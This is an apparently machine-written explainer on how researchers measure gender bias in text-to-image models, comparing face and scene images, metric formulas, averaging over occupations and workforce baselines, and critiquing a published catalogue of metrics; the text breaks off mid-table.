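# Gender Bias Metrics for Text-to-Image Models: Face Images and Full Scenes

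## What does a gender bias test of an image generator measure, and what are face and scene images?

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Researchers have most often tested Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and run, and OpenAI's DALL-E. No prompt describes a picture completely, so the model has to fill in the rest. "A photo of a chef", for example, doesn't specify the chef's gender, the chef's age or what is in the background. The model fills in these details based on patterns in the captioned images it was trained on. Researchers who test for gender bias look for regularities in how it does this across many pictures, since a single picture of a male chef is not evidence of one. For example, ninety out of a hundred pictures of a chef might show a man, or the kitchen might consistently change when "man" in the prompt is replaced with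 "woman".

"Bias" is usually a descriptive term in this context. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) uses it to mean measured skews in a model's output, without specifying how much skew is acceptable.

### The four steps of a test

Nearly every test follows the same four steps. The researcher writes prompts, generates many images from them, extracts something from each image (a gender label, a list of objects, a string of numbers) and computes a statistic. For example, Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, put each of 20 occupations into five sentence templates and ran every resulting prompt 20 times through each of four versions of Stable Diffusion, which made 8,000 images. A program called DeepFace labelled each image "Man" or "Woman". The statistic was the percentage of images labelled "Man", which was 76.4%.

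Most researchers write their prompts from templates with a blank for the occupation. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) uses four, which ask for a photo of the face, a portrait photo, a photo of the person smiling and a photo of the person at work. Other researchers use captions of real photographs or sentences written by a language model, which describe fuller situations. The wording can change the result. In Gupta and Brown's data, the percentage of men for the same occupation and model varied between templates, with an average standard deviation of 9.6 points in the oldest model and 13.3 in the newest. Some of that variation is probably chance, since each template had only 20 images. If the true share were one half, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 11 points. Their templates also range from "a headshot of"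 to "at work", and the figure of 76.4% combines all of them.

The second step calls for many images because one prompt can give very different pictures. Stable Diffusion and similar models start with random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the prompt. The computer produces the starting noise from a number called the random seed. The same prompt, seed and settings give the same picture again, so researchers change the seed to get a new one. Running a prompt with many seeds draws a sample of the model's output, and a larger sample has a smaller margin of error. Gupta and Brown had 100 images for each occupation and model, which leaves a margin of almost 10 percentage points either way when the true share is near one half. Seshadri and colleagues generated 500 for each occupation and prompt, which cuts the margin to about 4 points. Researchers who want only a single score for a whole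 model can use fewer images per prompt. The benchmark *BiasIG* (2026) uses eight, and using one instead changed the scores by only about 1%.

A researcher can also keep the seed fixed and change one word, so that "a man working as a chef" and "a woman working as a chef" start from identical noise. With these paired prompts, any difference between the two pictures comes from the gender word.

Tests differ most in the third step, extraction. People can do it by eye, as Hammad and Sowah (2025) did when they sorted close to 6,000 images for *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*. For larger sets, researchers use programs. A face detector finds a face in a picture and draws a box around it. A gender classifier takes the contents of the box and returns "male" or "female", usually with a probability. It has learned the distinction from photographs labelled by people.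 Researchers often run the two in sequence, as in *BAFIS* (2026), a study of occupational bias that pairs the detector YOLOv8 with the classifier FairFace.

Other tools work on the whole picture, for instance by using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from an image or a sentence so that similar content gives similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists by treating them as arrows in a space of many dimensions and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way. CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021, computes embeddings for images and text in one shared space because its developers trained it on pictures with their captions. To classify gender with CLIP, a researcher compares the image's embedding with those of "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man" and takes the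 closer one. Embeddings also allow comparisons without gender labels, such as how far a picture shifts when one word of the prompt changes. However, Stable Diffusion itself uses the text half of CLIP to process prompts, so an association between chefs and men could be present in both the generator and the measuring tool.

Visual question answering is more direct. A model takes an image and a question, such as "What is the gender of the person?", and returns an answer in words. The question can also be about a knife or a smile, so the method is useful for full scenes.

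Researchers combine these tools. Seshadri and colleagues used a face detector to keep only images with exactly one face, then used CLIP to assign a gender and discarded images for which CLIP's probability was below 0.9.

The final statistic can be as simple as the female share, which is the number of images read as female divided by the number read as female or male. Calling the result skewed requires a point of comparison. Seshadri and colleagues define bias as distance from an even split. Others compare the result with women's actual share of the job's workforce, and Gupta and Brown use both comparisons. The choice can determine whether a model is judged biased. Gupta and Brown cite labour statistics showing that women make up 87% of registered nurses in the United States. A model whose nurses were 87% female would match that workforce but be 37 percentage points from an even split.

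### The face of a chef, and a chef at work

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by an occupation, such as chef, and generated 100 images for each, showing a face and little else. They classified gender by comparing CLIP embeddings of these images with embeddings of photographs rather than sentences. They averaged the embeddings of portraits of people who identify as women, did the same for men, and assigned each generated image to the closer average. The proportion of chefs labelled male was far higher than in American labour statistics.

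To produce a scene such as a chef in a kitchen, the prompt has to name a setting or at least suggest one. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) uses a template that names a role, an activity and a place, so a prompt might read "a photo of a chef plating a dish in a kitchen". *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) asks only for a man or a woman "working as" a chef, using the same seed for both. In one pair of images printed in the paper, the man plates a dish while the woman smiles or poses for the camera.

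Chakraborty and colleagues use a model to describe every image under eight headings. Applying those headings to the two chefs shows roughly how much a close-up leaves out.

| Heading | The face of a chef | A chef at work in a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | Large and detailed | Small, and visible only if the chef faces the viewer |
| Grooming | Hair, beard, make-up, earrings | The same, less clearly, and partly under a hat |
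| Gaze | Into the camera or away from it | On the pan, on a colleague, into the camera |
| Attire | A collar, perhaps the edge of a hat | Jacket, apron, sleeves, gloves |
| Body | The tilt of the head | Stance, arms, what the hands are doing |
| Framing and setting | A close-up, because the prompt asks for one | A portrait or a wide shot, in a home or a restaurant |
| Activity | Hardly any | Chopping, plating, giving orders, standing idle |
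| Objects | Hardly any | Knives, pans, food, the stove |

Kolli and colleagues use a longer list of 30 attributes, grouped into people, objects, camera and scene. Some attributes describe the whole picture, for example whether its colours are warm.

A face image is a generated image centred on a face, with little room for background or objects. A scene image is one that shows a full scene, with people, objects, background or other elements. The distinction comes from *Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to sort a catalogue of published bias metrics.

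In practice, the boundary between face and scene images is a matter of degree, and the prompt does not guarantee which kind the model produces. Even when the prompt included the words "working as", a third of the images Chakraborty and colleagues examined cut the person off above the hips. Hammad and Sowah used job titles alone, which gave them even less control. One model, Stable Cascade, produced buildings for "an architect". Most of the astronauts wore helmets that hid the face, which left 93 usable images out of a planned 200. An image is unreadable when no single gender can be assigned to it, because it has no person, no visible face or several people. This is rare in close-ups but can easily happen in full scenes, such as a busy kitchen with three cooks, one of them bent over the stove.

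Moving from the face to the scene can also change the request. In the two Stable Diffusion models and Meta's Emu, Hammad and Sowah got mostly men for "a chef" and more women for "a person cooking in the kitchen". The contrast is suggestive but weak, because the kitchen result for Emu and Stable Cascade did not differ significantly from an even split (p-values of 0.057 and 0.484). The second prompt also drops the job title, and cooking at home is different from cooking for a living. A fair comparison of faces with scenes keeps the occupation in both prompts.

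### Two directions of bias

The male majority among the chefs' faces and the woman who poses instead of plating illustrate two kinds of bias, which Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) distinguish by what the prompt contains in their survey *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation*. Context-to-gender bias exists when a prompt that names no gender does not produce women and men with equal probability. To test for it, the tester supplies a context, such as a chef, and looks at which gender appears. Gender-to-context bias exists when a gender word in the prompt significantly changes the context of the image, such as its objects or background. Here the tester supplies the gender and looks at everything else in the image.

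The first definition includes equal probability, so a researcher who compares results with the workforce is measuring something slightly different under the same name.

Face images are enough to measure context-to-gender bias, because the count needs only one readable face per picture. They are of little use in the other direction, when the prompt specifies the gender. The four models that Chakraborty and colleagues tested produced the requested gender in at least 97% of images, so counting the women in response to a prompt for a woman would only confirm that the model nearly always follows the instruction. The useful differences are in posture, objects and setting, most of which a close-up crops out. Face images can still show differences in expression or apparent age, but comparing objects and backgrounds requires a full scene.

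In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) tested for gender bias using sets of three prompts, identical except for the word "person", "woman" or "man". They generated the images for each set from the same seed. In one example, the musical instrument changes with the gender word. They do not treat every such difference as harmful. A dress that appears more often with women may be no problem, they argue, but a kitchen might be. The statistic can establish that kitchens appear at different rates, but a person has to judge whether that matters.

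### What the labels leave out

A generated chef is not a real person and has no gender identity. A classifier, CLIP or a human annotator instead judges perceived gender, the gender a viewer would assign from appearance. Chakraborty and colleagues make this explicit by asking how a typical viewer would most likely perceive the person's gender presentation. So a judgment can be "accurate" only in the sense that it agrees with human viewers or with the word in the prompt.

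Nearly all tests also use only two labels, male and female. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, counted 6 papers out of 36 that went beyond these. Seshadri and colleagues justify using two labels on the grounds that nobody can tell from a photograph that a person is non-binary, and guessing risks misrepresenting a marginalised group. That is a fair argument against a third label, but using two leaves non-binary people out of the statistics altogether, and a model that never depicted anyone of ambiguous appearance could still get a perfect score. Wan and colleagues add that current classifiers fail to represent transgender people.

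Forcing a classifier to choose between two genders also hides uncertain cases. Chakraborty and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 label images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and allowed it to answer "unclear". It never gave the opposite of the gender in the prompt, but it chose "unclear" for 13% of the women and 1% of the men. A classifier with only two options would have labeled all of those women either male or female. Paired prompts have the same limitation, because the gender label comes from the prompt instead of the picture, and the words used are nearly always "man" and "woman".

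## How does the published catalogue sort metrics by image type, and does the sorting hold?

Luna and colleagues presented *Context Matters* in Montreal in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Their catalogue covers papers from 2023 to 2025 at nine conferences. Five of the conferences focus on machine learning or computer vision (NeurIPS, ICLR, CVPR, ECCV and ICCV), two on language processing (ACL and EMNLP) and two on the ethics of computing (AIES and FAccT itself). A paper qualified if it evaluated images from a text-to-image model and measured some gender disparity with a concrete procedure. The catalogue includes 33 such papers. Each procedure has its own row, so the five papers with two procedures appear twice.

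Besides the image type, each row gives an "audited subject", which is what the researchers measured (such as a gender label or the objects in the picture), and an "acquisition method", which is how they obtained it. Each row also assigns the metric to one of three categories. A gender prediction metric labels the gender in each image and compares the counts. An embedding similarity metric compares images numerically without gender labels, for example by testing whether pictures of "a chef" are closer to pictures of "a male chef" or "a female chef". A downstream task metric checks whether another task, such as safety filtering, gives different results for pictures of women and men.

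The category depends on what the test compares in the end. Bianchi and colleagues used embeddings to classify their faces but then counted the labels, so their row comes under gender prediction.

### What the rows add up to

Luna and colleagues print no totals. Counting the rows of their table gives these:

| Metric category | Face | Scene | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender prediction | 22 | 6 | 28 |
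| Embedding similarity | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Downstream task | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 26 | 12 | 38 |

One row is doubtful. It names a paper by "Jiang et al" at ICCV 2025, but its citation leads to a paper by Kang and colleagues that has its own row, and the bibliography lists no paper by Jiang. Without the doubtful row, the catalogue would have 37 rows, 21 of them in the largest cell.

Face tests mostly count women and men, since a close-up offers little else to measure. Half of the scene rows also just count genders, even though full scenes make it possible to measure objects and backgrounds. Only one row in the catalogue lists objects as the audited subject. It comes from *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, which swapped "person", "woman" and "man" in otherwise identical prompts.

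The choice of venues explains part of this gap. The 2024 survey by Wu and colleagues lists two studies that are not in the catalogue, both cited as preprints. Mannering compares the objects in pictures of women and men, and Zhang and colleagues compare the clothing. The catalogue also leaves out journals. Luna and colleagues mention an audit of how DALL-E 2 depicts 153 occupations, which appeared in a communication journal, but the catalogue has no row for it.

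The share of rows that use face images has also grown, from 8 of 13 in 2023 and 6 of 10 in 2024 to 12 of 15 in 2025. All but one of the 2025 rows use gender prediction. Several of that year's titles announce a method for reducing bias, and a gender count is a convenient figure to compare before and after applying such a method.

The labelling tools also differ between the face and scene rows. Of the 22 face rows that predict gender, 16 use a classifier. Only one of the six scene rows does, and the other five use visual question answering or a captioning program. So if a published scene test shows more men than a published face test, the cause could be the tool rather than the type of image.

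### Portraits, pairs and astronauts

Luna and colleagues define image type by whether the picture leaves room for much besides a face. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the attributes describe which part of an image a test analyses. These criteria differ, because a researcher can generate an image of a busy kitchen and then examine only the chef's face. Neither criterion accounts for all the labels when checked against the papers themselves.

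Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) tested 26 models in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, which has one scene row and one face row in the catalogue. For the scene row, they used captions from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday situations. A typical caption describes a man at bat while the umpire looks on. They changed the gender words in the captions and measured whether the generated images then matched their captions less well, using human ratings and an automatic score based on CLIP. For the face row, they used prompts that name an occupation or describe a person, and had CLIP detect the gender in each image.

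The two labels follow the prompts, which is reasonable. But Lee and colleagues changed the metric along with the prompts, so comparing the two rows can't isolate the effect of image type. The face label is also imprecise, because prompts that name an occupation don't specify a close-up.

*The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (Wan and Chang, 2024) is a clearer mismatch. Its prompts ask for two people, for example a CEO on the left and an assistant on the right. Human annotators judged whether each person looked masculine or feminine. Each person who fitted the stereotype for their job scored 1, each who did not scored −1, and the final score was the average. Luna and colleagues code this as a face test, even though computing the score requires knowing where each person stands in the picture.

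DALL-E 3's occupational stereotype score rose from 10 for images of one person to 47 for images of two, on a scale from −100 to 100. An auditor who took the "face" label literally and tested only portraits would miss the increase.

The catalogue is inconsistent in labelling Wan and Chang's test as a face test and *HRS-Bench* as a scene test. The face label can be defended if image type means the part of the picture that researchers analyse, because Wan and Chang's annotators judged only the people and ignored the office behind them. But *HRS-Bench* should then count as a face test too, since its developers, Bakr and colleagues, detected the faces in their images and estimated gender from those, according to Wan and colleagues. If image type instead means the composition of the picture, the scene label for *HRS-Bench* can stand, but Wan and Chang's test should have it too.

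In *TIBET*, Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023) present a tool that accepts any prompt. They tested it on 11 occupations and on 100 varied prompts, including "astronauts cooking dinner on the moon" and "a boy at a museum". The catalogue lists the tool under face images and gender prediction, but the astronaut prompt describes a full scene, and the museum prompt already specifies the gender, which leaves no gender split to count.

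TIBET's metric category is questionable too. TIBET compares the images from a prompt with images from altered versions of it, and measures how unevenly the similarities are spread using the mean absolute deviation, their average distance from their mean. The catalogue includes other metrics that apply this statistic to gender counts, which may explain the category. Chinchure and colleagues do ask an image-reading model "What is the gender of the person?", but they add the answers to a longer list of concepts. Wu and colleagues' survey lists TIBET's measured attribute as "concept", not "gender".

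*Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) fits the face-image category, although some of its prompts describe everyday situations such as a concert or a dinner. Naik and Nushi compared those pictures by country, not by gender. For the gender test, they tried several wordings to get clear, prominent faces and chose "a portrait of" for DALL-E 2 and "a photo of" for Stable Diffusion. They then dropped the occupations that still failed to produce such faces. "A garbage collector" tended to give containers, "a truck driver" gave trucks, and photographers' faces were hidden by their cameras. The 44 remaining occupations therefore had mostly readable faces.

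The "face" label is fair here, but the catalogue leaves out another gender comparison in the same paper. Naik and Nushi also measured how closely generated pictures of, for example, female and male announcers resemble web photographs found with the same words. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, where a lower number means a closer resemblance, DALL-E 2 scored 164 for male announcers and 237 for female ones. Under Luna and colleagues' own rule, the catalogue should have included a row for this gender disparity.

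These cases suggest that image type is a property of each generated picture, not of the metric's formula. The catalogue lists the metric of Teo and colleagues under faces and that of Saeed and colleagues under scenes, but it describes both in the same words, as a comparison of female and male proportions. The prompt is a better guide to image type than the formula, but it does not fully determine what the model generates, as the containers for "a garbage collector" showed. A single test can therefore produce a mixture of image types.

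A label for a whole test is therefore best treated as a rough description of what the researchers meant to generate. Recording how each image is framed would be more exact.

The overall pattern holds despite the errors. If Wan and Chang's test and TIBET both move to the scene column, with TIBET under embedding similarity as the nearest fit, gender prediction has 20 of 24 face rows and 7 of 14 scene rows, still a large difference.

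### Other ways of sorting the same tests

Two surveys from 2024 cover much of the same literature without using image type. In April, Wan and colleagues sorted 36 papers by the kind of bias they examine. For gender they found seven kinds:

- which gender appears when the prompt is neutral
- occupations
- personal characteristics and interests
- stereotypical objects
- image quality
- power
- sexual or otherwise explicit content

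Of the 32 papers on gender, 23 dealt with occupations, three with objects and one with power. The catalogue sorts metrics separately, by whether researchers classify a characteristic or measure it through embeddings.

This scheme shows which subjects researchers have neglected. It lists Wan and Chang's test under both occupations and power, which shows what is distinctive about the test better than the catalogue does. But it would put a study of chefs' faces and a study of chefs at work in the same category, occupational bias measured by classification, even if only the second could show which person is holding the knife.

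The survey by Wu and colleagues followed in August. Two of its three authors, Yankun Wu and Noa Garcia, later worked on the catalogue. The survey classifies bias by direction, from context to gender or from gender to context, and lists the source and subject of each study's prompts. The table below shows its descriptions beside the catalogue's labels.

| Test | Catalogue's labels | Prompt subject and measured attribute in the 2024 survey |
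|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, changed captions | Scene, downstream task | MS-COCO captions; embedding |
| Lee and colleagues, occupations and descriptions | Face, gender prediction | Adjectives and professions; gender |
| Wan and Chang | Face, gender prediction | Two professions; gender |
| Chinchure and colleagues | Face, gender prediction | Creative prompts and real users' prompts; concept |
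| Naik and Nushi | Face, gender prediction | Adjectives and professions; gender |

The older descriptions are more informative. For example, a reader who sees "two professions" knows immediately that Wan and Chang's pictures are not ordinary portraits. The catalogue has no column for prompts, so readers have to open the paper to check an image type.

"Profession" could mean either a headshot or a workplace, and the survey's grouping of metrics is also inconsistent. Wu and colleagues link "distribution metrics" to context-to-gender bias and "bias tendency metrics" to gender-to-context bias. But they put a test of object differences in the distribution group and the percentage of women in the tendency group, when their definitions imply the reverse. A third group, for quality metrics, includes the Fréchet Inception Distance comparison that the catalogue omits.

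A more recent survey, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, lists six types of bias. One of them, "composition bias", occurs when pictures that combine several elements, such as a subject, an object and an action, systematically put certain subjects in biased roles or positions. For example, a model might always make the man the chef and the woman the waiter. With this category, the survey comes closest to recognising that some biases appear only in full scenes. The other five types don't distinguish between faces and scenes, so "representation bias", an uneven share of each group, could describe a hundred headshots or a hundred pictures of crowded restaurants.

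None of these schemes can replace the others. Someone choosing a test for a restaurant advertisement would need to know which bias is being measured, how it is measured and in what kind of picture, and no scheme covers all three.

### From metrics to harms and risk tiers

Luna and colleagues built the catalogue to help people audit image generators for specific uses. They borrow their framework from the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that sorts uses of artificial intelligence by risk. The law bans uses with unacceptable risk, sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, requires disclosure for limited-risk uses, and places no specific duties on minimal-risk uses. The same model can fall into different tiers depending on how people use it, so a tendency to draw men may matter much more in a police sketch than in a classroom illustration.

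Luna and colleagues distinguish five types of harm to connect metrics with these uses. Representational harm concerns who appears in the pictures and who is missing. Stereotyping harm arises when pictures tie a gender to particular roles or traits, and dignitary harm when they degrade or sexualise people. Quality-of-service harm occurs when the model works less well for one gender, for example by failing to show a female doctor when the prompt requests one. Downstream allocative impact covers effects on decisions and opportunities, including viewers' beliefs about who belongs in a job. Luna and colleagues treat each harm as a hypothesis to investigate and do not infer real-world harm from a metric alone.

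Each of their "THUMB cards" is a single form that describes a use, how bias might show up in it, an example, the harms to consider and the metrics to run. They wrote three cards, one each for forensic images (high risk), public communication in media and health (limited risk), and educational or creative pictures (minimal risk).

In the forensic example, a police investigator asks for a sketch of a person who committed a robbery. The model might draw a man by default. It might also show women in revealing clothes and submissive postures, and men in aggressive ones. The card calls for all three metric categories, along with records of the generation settings, the known weaknesses of the labelling tools and checks with different seeds and wordings.

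The health card has two main examples, "patients in a waiting room" and a woman or man doctor encouraging vaccination. The concerns include who appears as a patient and whether a request for a female doctor produces a doctor at all. Luna and colleagues suggest starting with gender counts, then adding embedding comparisons and downstream tests such as safety filtering. These again cover all three categories, though with less demanding documentation. For educational and creative pictures, they treat gender counts as the baseline and the rest as optional.

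The cards recommend metric categories but never image types, which leaves a gap in both examples. A forensic sketch is usually a portrait, and a close-up would not show the postures in the card's example. Yet of the five papers that the forensic card cites for embedding and downstream metrics, the catalogue lists four as applying those metrics to scene images. An embedding comparison can be computed on a portrait, but the catalogue offers no evidence that it is as informative there as on a scene.

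For gender counts in public communication, Luna and colleagues cite papers with both face tests and scene tests. A face test can assign one gender to each picture, but a waiting room full of patients has no single gender. An auditor must therefore decide whether to count people or pictures, and the card doesn't specify which. For example, if one picture shows a lone man and another shows nine women, the pair is 90% female by person but 50% female by picture, with each picture labelled by its majority gender.

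The metric categories are not applied entirely consistently either. A 2024 paper on factual accuracy tests whether the model draws the correct gender, and the catalogue places this test under gender prediction. But the table that links harms to metrics lists the paper under gender prediction for public communication and under downstream tasks for education.

Luna and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tried the full procedure with the developers, auditors and policymakers who would use it, and that the catalogue is not exhaustive and does not rank the metrics. The cards give no threshold for acceptable skew, so two auditors could follow the same card, get the same percentage and disagree about whether the model passes.

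## How is gender bias computed from face images?

Most published gender counts use faces. The calculation is simple, but the result depends heavily on how the researcher averages over occupations and what share of women they treat as unbiased.

### From a prompt to a count

The template has to specify a face, as in "A photo of the face of a [occupation]". Some templates control the picture more tightly. For example, *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) prompted Stable Diffusion XL for a "closeup headshot facing forward" of someone looking at the camera. It also used a negative prompt, a list of things the model should avoid, to exclude cartoons, paintings and black-and-white pictures.

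Cropping each image to the detected face keeps objects such as an apron or a stove from influencing the gender label. AlDahoul and colleagues built a classifier that turns the cropped face into an embedding and uses it to assign a gender. They trained the classifier on FairFace, a dataset of labelled photographs with 86,744 faces in its training set. Some researchers don't crop the images. Bianchi and colleagues, for example, ran CLIP on the whole picture and relied on the prompt to keep the background small.

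The last step is to count the women and men, so any classifier error affects the result. Leaving out unreadable images can also change the female share. Suppose a batch of 24 images has 14 men, 6 women and 4 unreadable pictures. The female share is 6 out of 20, or 0.30. If all four unreadable pictures were meant to show women, the share would have been 0.42, and if they were all meant to show men, it would have been 0.25. Readers therefore need the number of discarded images as well as the share.

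### Five formulas for one batch

Take the 20 readable images, with m = 14 men and f = 6 women. The proportions are 0.7 and 0.3. Researchers summarise such a batch in several ways:

- **Female share:** f/(m + f) = 6/20 = 0.30.
- **Mean absolute deviation from parity:** the average distance of the two proportions from one half, (|0.7 − 0.5| + |0.3 − 0.5|)/2 = 0.20.
- **Absolute count gap:** |m − f|/(m + f) = 8/20 = 0.40.
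- **Total variation distance:** half the sum of the differences between the measured proportions and a target distribution. With an even split as the target, this is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.20.
- **Divergence from a uniform distribution:** 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.5) = 0.34 − 0.22, or about 0.12 bits. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how far one distribution is from another.

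With two genders, the last four metrics give the same information on different scales, because each depends only on how far the female share is from one half.

| Men and women in 20 images | Female share | Mean absolute deviation, total variation | Count gap | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 and 6 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 6 and 14 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
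| 18 and 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 20 and 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

A batch of 14 men and 6 women has 40% of the maximum count gap but only 12% of the maximum divergence, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the skew. The size of a reported improvement therefore depends on the metric. A correction that moves a model from 18 men in 20 to 14 men in 20 halves the count gap but cuts the divergence by 78%. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them gives 0.13 bits for the batch of 14 men and 6 women, but infinity for a batch of 20 men.

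Mean absolute deviation and total variation distance are equal here only because there are two labels. The first divides the sum of the differences by the number of labels, while the second always divides it by two. If every image gets the same label, both are 0.50 with two possible labels. With three, the mean absolute deviation is 0.44 and the total variation distance is 0.67. A researcher who adds a third gender label can't compare the new scores directly with the old ones.

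None of the formulas includes a margin of error. An unbiased model would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 in about 12% of batches of 20, so this batch alone is weak evidence of a skew.

### Averaging over occupations

A test usually covers many occupations, so the researcher has to combine the scores for each batch of images into one number. Suppose one prompt yields only men and another only women. A signed score that runs from −1 for all men to +1 for all women averages 0, because the model has no overall lean towards either gender. The absolute count gap is 1 for each batch, so it also averages 1, which reflects that the model never mixes genders within an occupation.

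The researcher has to compute the absolute score for each occupation before averaging, because pooling the images first can cancel out opposite biases. For example, ten images of male chefs and ten of female nurses make an evenly split pool, so every formula above gives its unbiased value.

Something close to this happened with real models. Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022), in *DALL-EVAL*, generated nine images for each of 83 professions with three models and asked BLIP-2, a visual question answering model, whether the person looked male or female. They reported both kinds of score:

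| Model | Average signed score (−1 male, +1 female) | Mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|
| minDALL-E | −0.25 | 0.198 |
| Karlo | −0.22 | 0.355 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | −0.42 | 0.362 |

minDALL-E leans slightly further towards men than Karlo by the signed score, but Karlo is far more skewed by the absolute score. The list of professions in the *Supplementary Materials for DALL-EVAL* shows why. Karlo produced only men for 22 professions, including chefs, and only women for 11, including nurses. minDALL-E produced only men for three professions and only women for none. The two columns together also show that Karlo and Stable Diffusion are almost equally one-sided within professions, but Stable Diffusion's skews go towards men more often.

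However, chance inflates absolute scores. Nine images can't split evenly, and even an unbiased model would give a split more uneven than five to four about half the time. With batches of nine, its mean absolute deviation would average about 0.14, so a good part of minDALL-E's 0.198 could be noise. With 100 images per profession, it would average 0.04. Signed scores avoid this problem because chance errors in opposite directions cancel out.

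The catalogue's "face" label is imprecise here too, because the prompts described "a person who works as" something, and Cho and colleagues also checked their images for skirts and suits.

### An even split or the actual workforce?

The choice of target can matter much more than the choice of formula. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) ranked 146 professions by women's share of the American workforce and divided them into fifths. Women make up 26.5% of the workforce on average in the second-lowest fifth and 68.4% in the second-highest. If 6 of 20 images show women, that 30% share is 3.5 points above the first average, 38.4 points below the second, and 20 points below an even split.

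Using parity as the target assumes that a prompt that doesn't specify gender gives the model no reason to favour one. Parity needs no data, doesn't go out of date and is the same in every country. But it doesn't distinguish a model that reproduces an existing imbalance from one that introduces a new one.

Labour statistics make that distinction possible, but they require more assumptions. The researcher has to choose a country and a year, which the prompt doesn't specify. Luccioni et al. and Bianchi et al. both chose the United States. The researcher also has to match official job categories to the words in the prompt, and compare workers' self-reported gender with the perceived gender of people in the images. Most importantly, the researcher accepts the present workforce as the standard. If a model produced 7.5% women for the most male-dominated fifth of professions, it would match the workforce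 average for those professions exactly, but a girl looking for pictures of those jobs would still see very few women.

Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, argue that parity is the wrong standard for measuring stereotypes. A stereotype, in their definition, exaggerates how common a trait really is in a group, and it has a direction. If a model produced mostly female doctors, that would be a bias but not a stereotype, since the familiar stereotype is that doctors are men. Their stereotype score is therefore

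max(0, share in the generated images − share in the real world).

For the stereotype that a job is for men, the batch with 70% men scores 0 if men make up 73.5% of the workforce and 0.384 if they make up 31.6%.

Their clearest example against parity is the turban. By their figures, 0.2% of Iranians wear one, so a model that satisfied parity would put turbans on half the Iranians it depicts. This is a good argument against parity for turbans, but a weaker one against parity for gender, because the real population is split almost evenly.

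The score also ignores any skew in the other direction. When the image model FLUX.1 was prompted for "an Indian person", only 31.6% of the pictures showed men, although men make up 51% of the population. More than two thirds showed women, yet the stereotype score is 0. An auditor who wants to know which gender is underrepresented also needs the percentage of pictures that show each gender.

Where Dehdashtian and colleagues found no real-world share, they assumed 50%, even for Mexicans wearing sombreros. In Stable Diffusion 3's images, 17.6% of Mexicans wore sombreros, and the model scored 0. For gender, the same default would make parity the baseline again for any job without workforce data. The printed formula for the generated share also mistakenly multiplies probabilities across all the images, which would push almost any result to 0 or 1. The published figures look like ordinary proportions,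 and anyone reusing the score should compute the share that way.

Some researchers compare the same images with both an even split and the actual workforce. *Evaluating diversity and stereotypes amongst AI generated representations of healthcare providers* (2025) scores DALL-E's images of health workers for diversity on a scale where 5 points means an even split. Women's 37% share of American physicians corresponds to 3.7 points. The images averaged 3.2, which the article describes as aligning well with the workforce. This comparison is loose because a diversity score of this kind normally doesn't show which gender is the majority, so an average of 3.2 could include some specialties with mostly women and others with mostly men.

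### The first large face counts

Bianchi and colleagues compared ten occupations, including chefs, with American labour statistics for 2021. Their method classified all 100 images of nurses, all 100 of housekeepers and all 100 of flight attendants as female. The flight attendants are the most telling case, because women are only a slight majority of the real workforce. This result doesn't prove that the model never produces a male flight attendant. If 3% of its flight attendants were men, a batch of 100 would still contain none about 5% of the time. Bianchi and colleagues got similar results with other templates.

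Luccioni and colleagues covered far more jobs. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2 the prompt "Photo portrait of a" followed by one of 146 professions. Each system made 210 images of a laboratory technician, for example. One program then wrote a caption for each image, and another gave the one word that best described the person's appearance. The researchers looked for words such as "woman" and "man" in both outputs, rather than forcing a choice between two genders. Nearly 98% of the captions contained a gendered word, but only 46% of the one-word answers did.

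Of the gendered captions, 38% mentioned a woman for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL-E 2. Women's average share of the workforce in these professions was 47%. The one-word answers gave similar percentages, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on a single tool. The largest shortfall was for clerks, where the share of captions mentioning a woman was 57 percentage points below women's share of the workforce. For singers, it was 29 points above.

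Luccioni and colleagues also devised a method that needs no gender words in the output. They generated 2,040 reference images from prompts that combined a gender word with an ethnicity, and grouped their embeddings into 24 clusters of similar images. They then assigned every profession image to a cluster and calculated the percentage that fell into clusters where "woman" was one of the two most common gender words in the prompts. The table compares these percentages with women's share of the workforce, with the professions grouped into fifths.

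| Women in the workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
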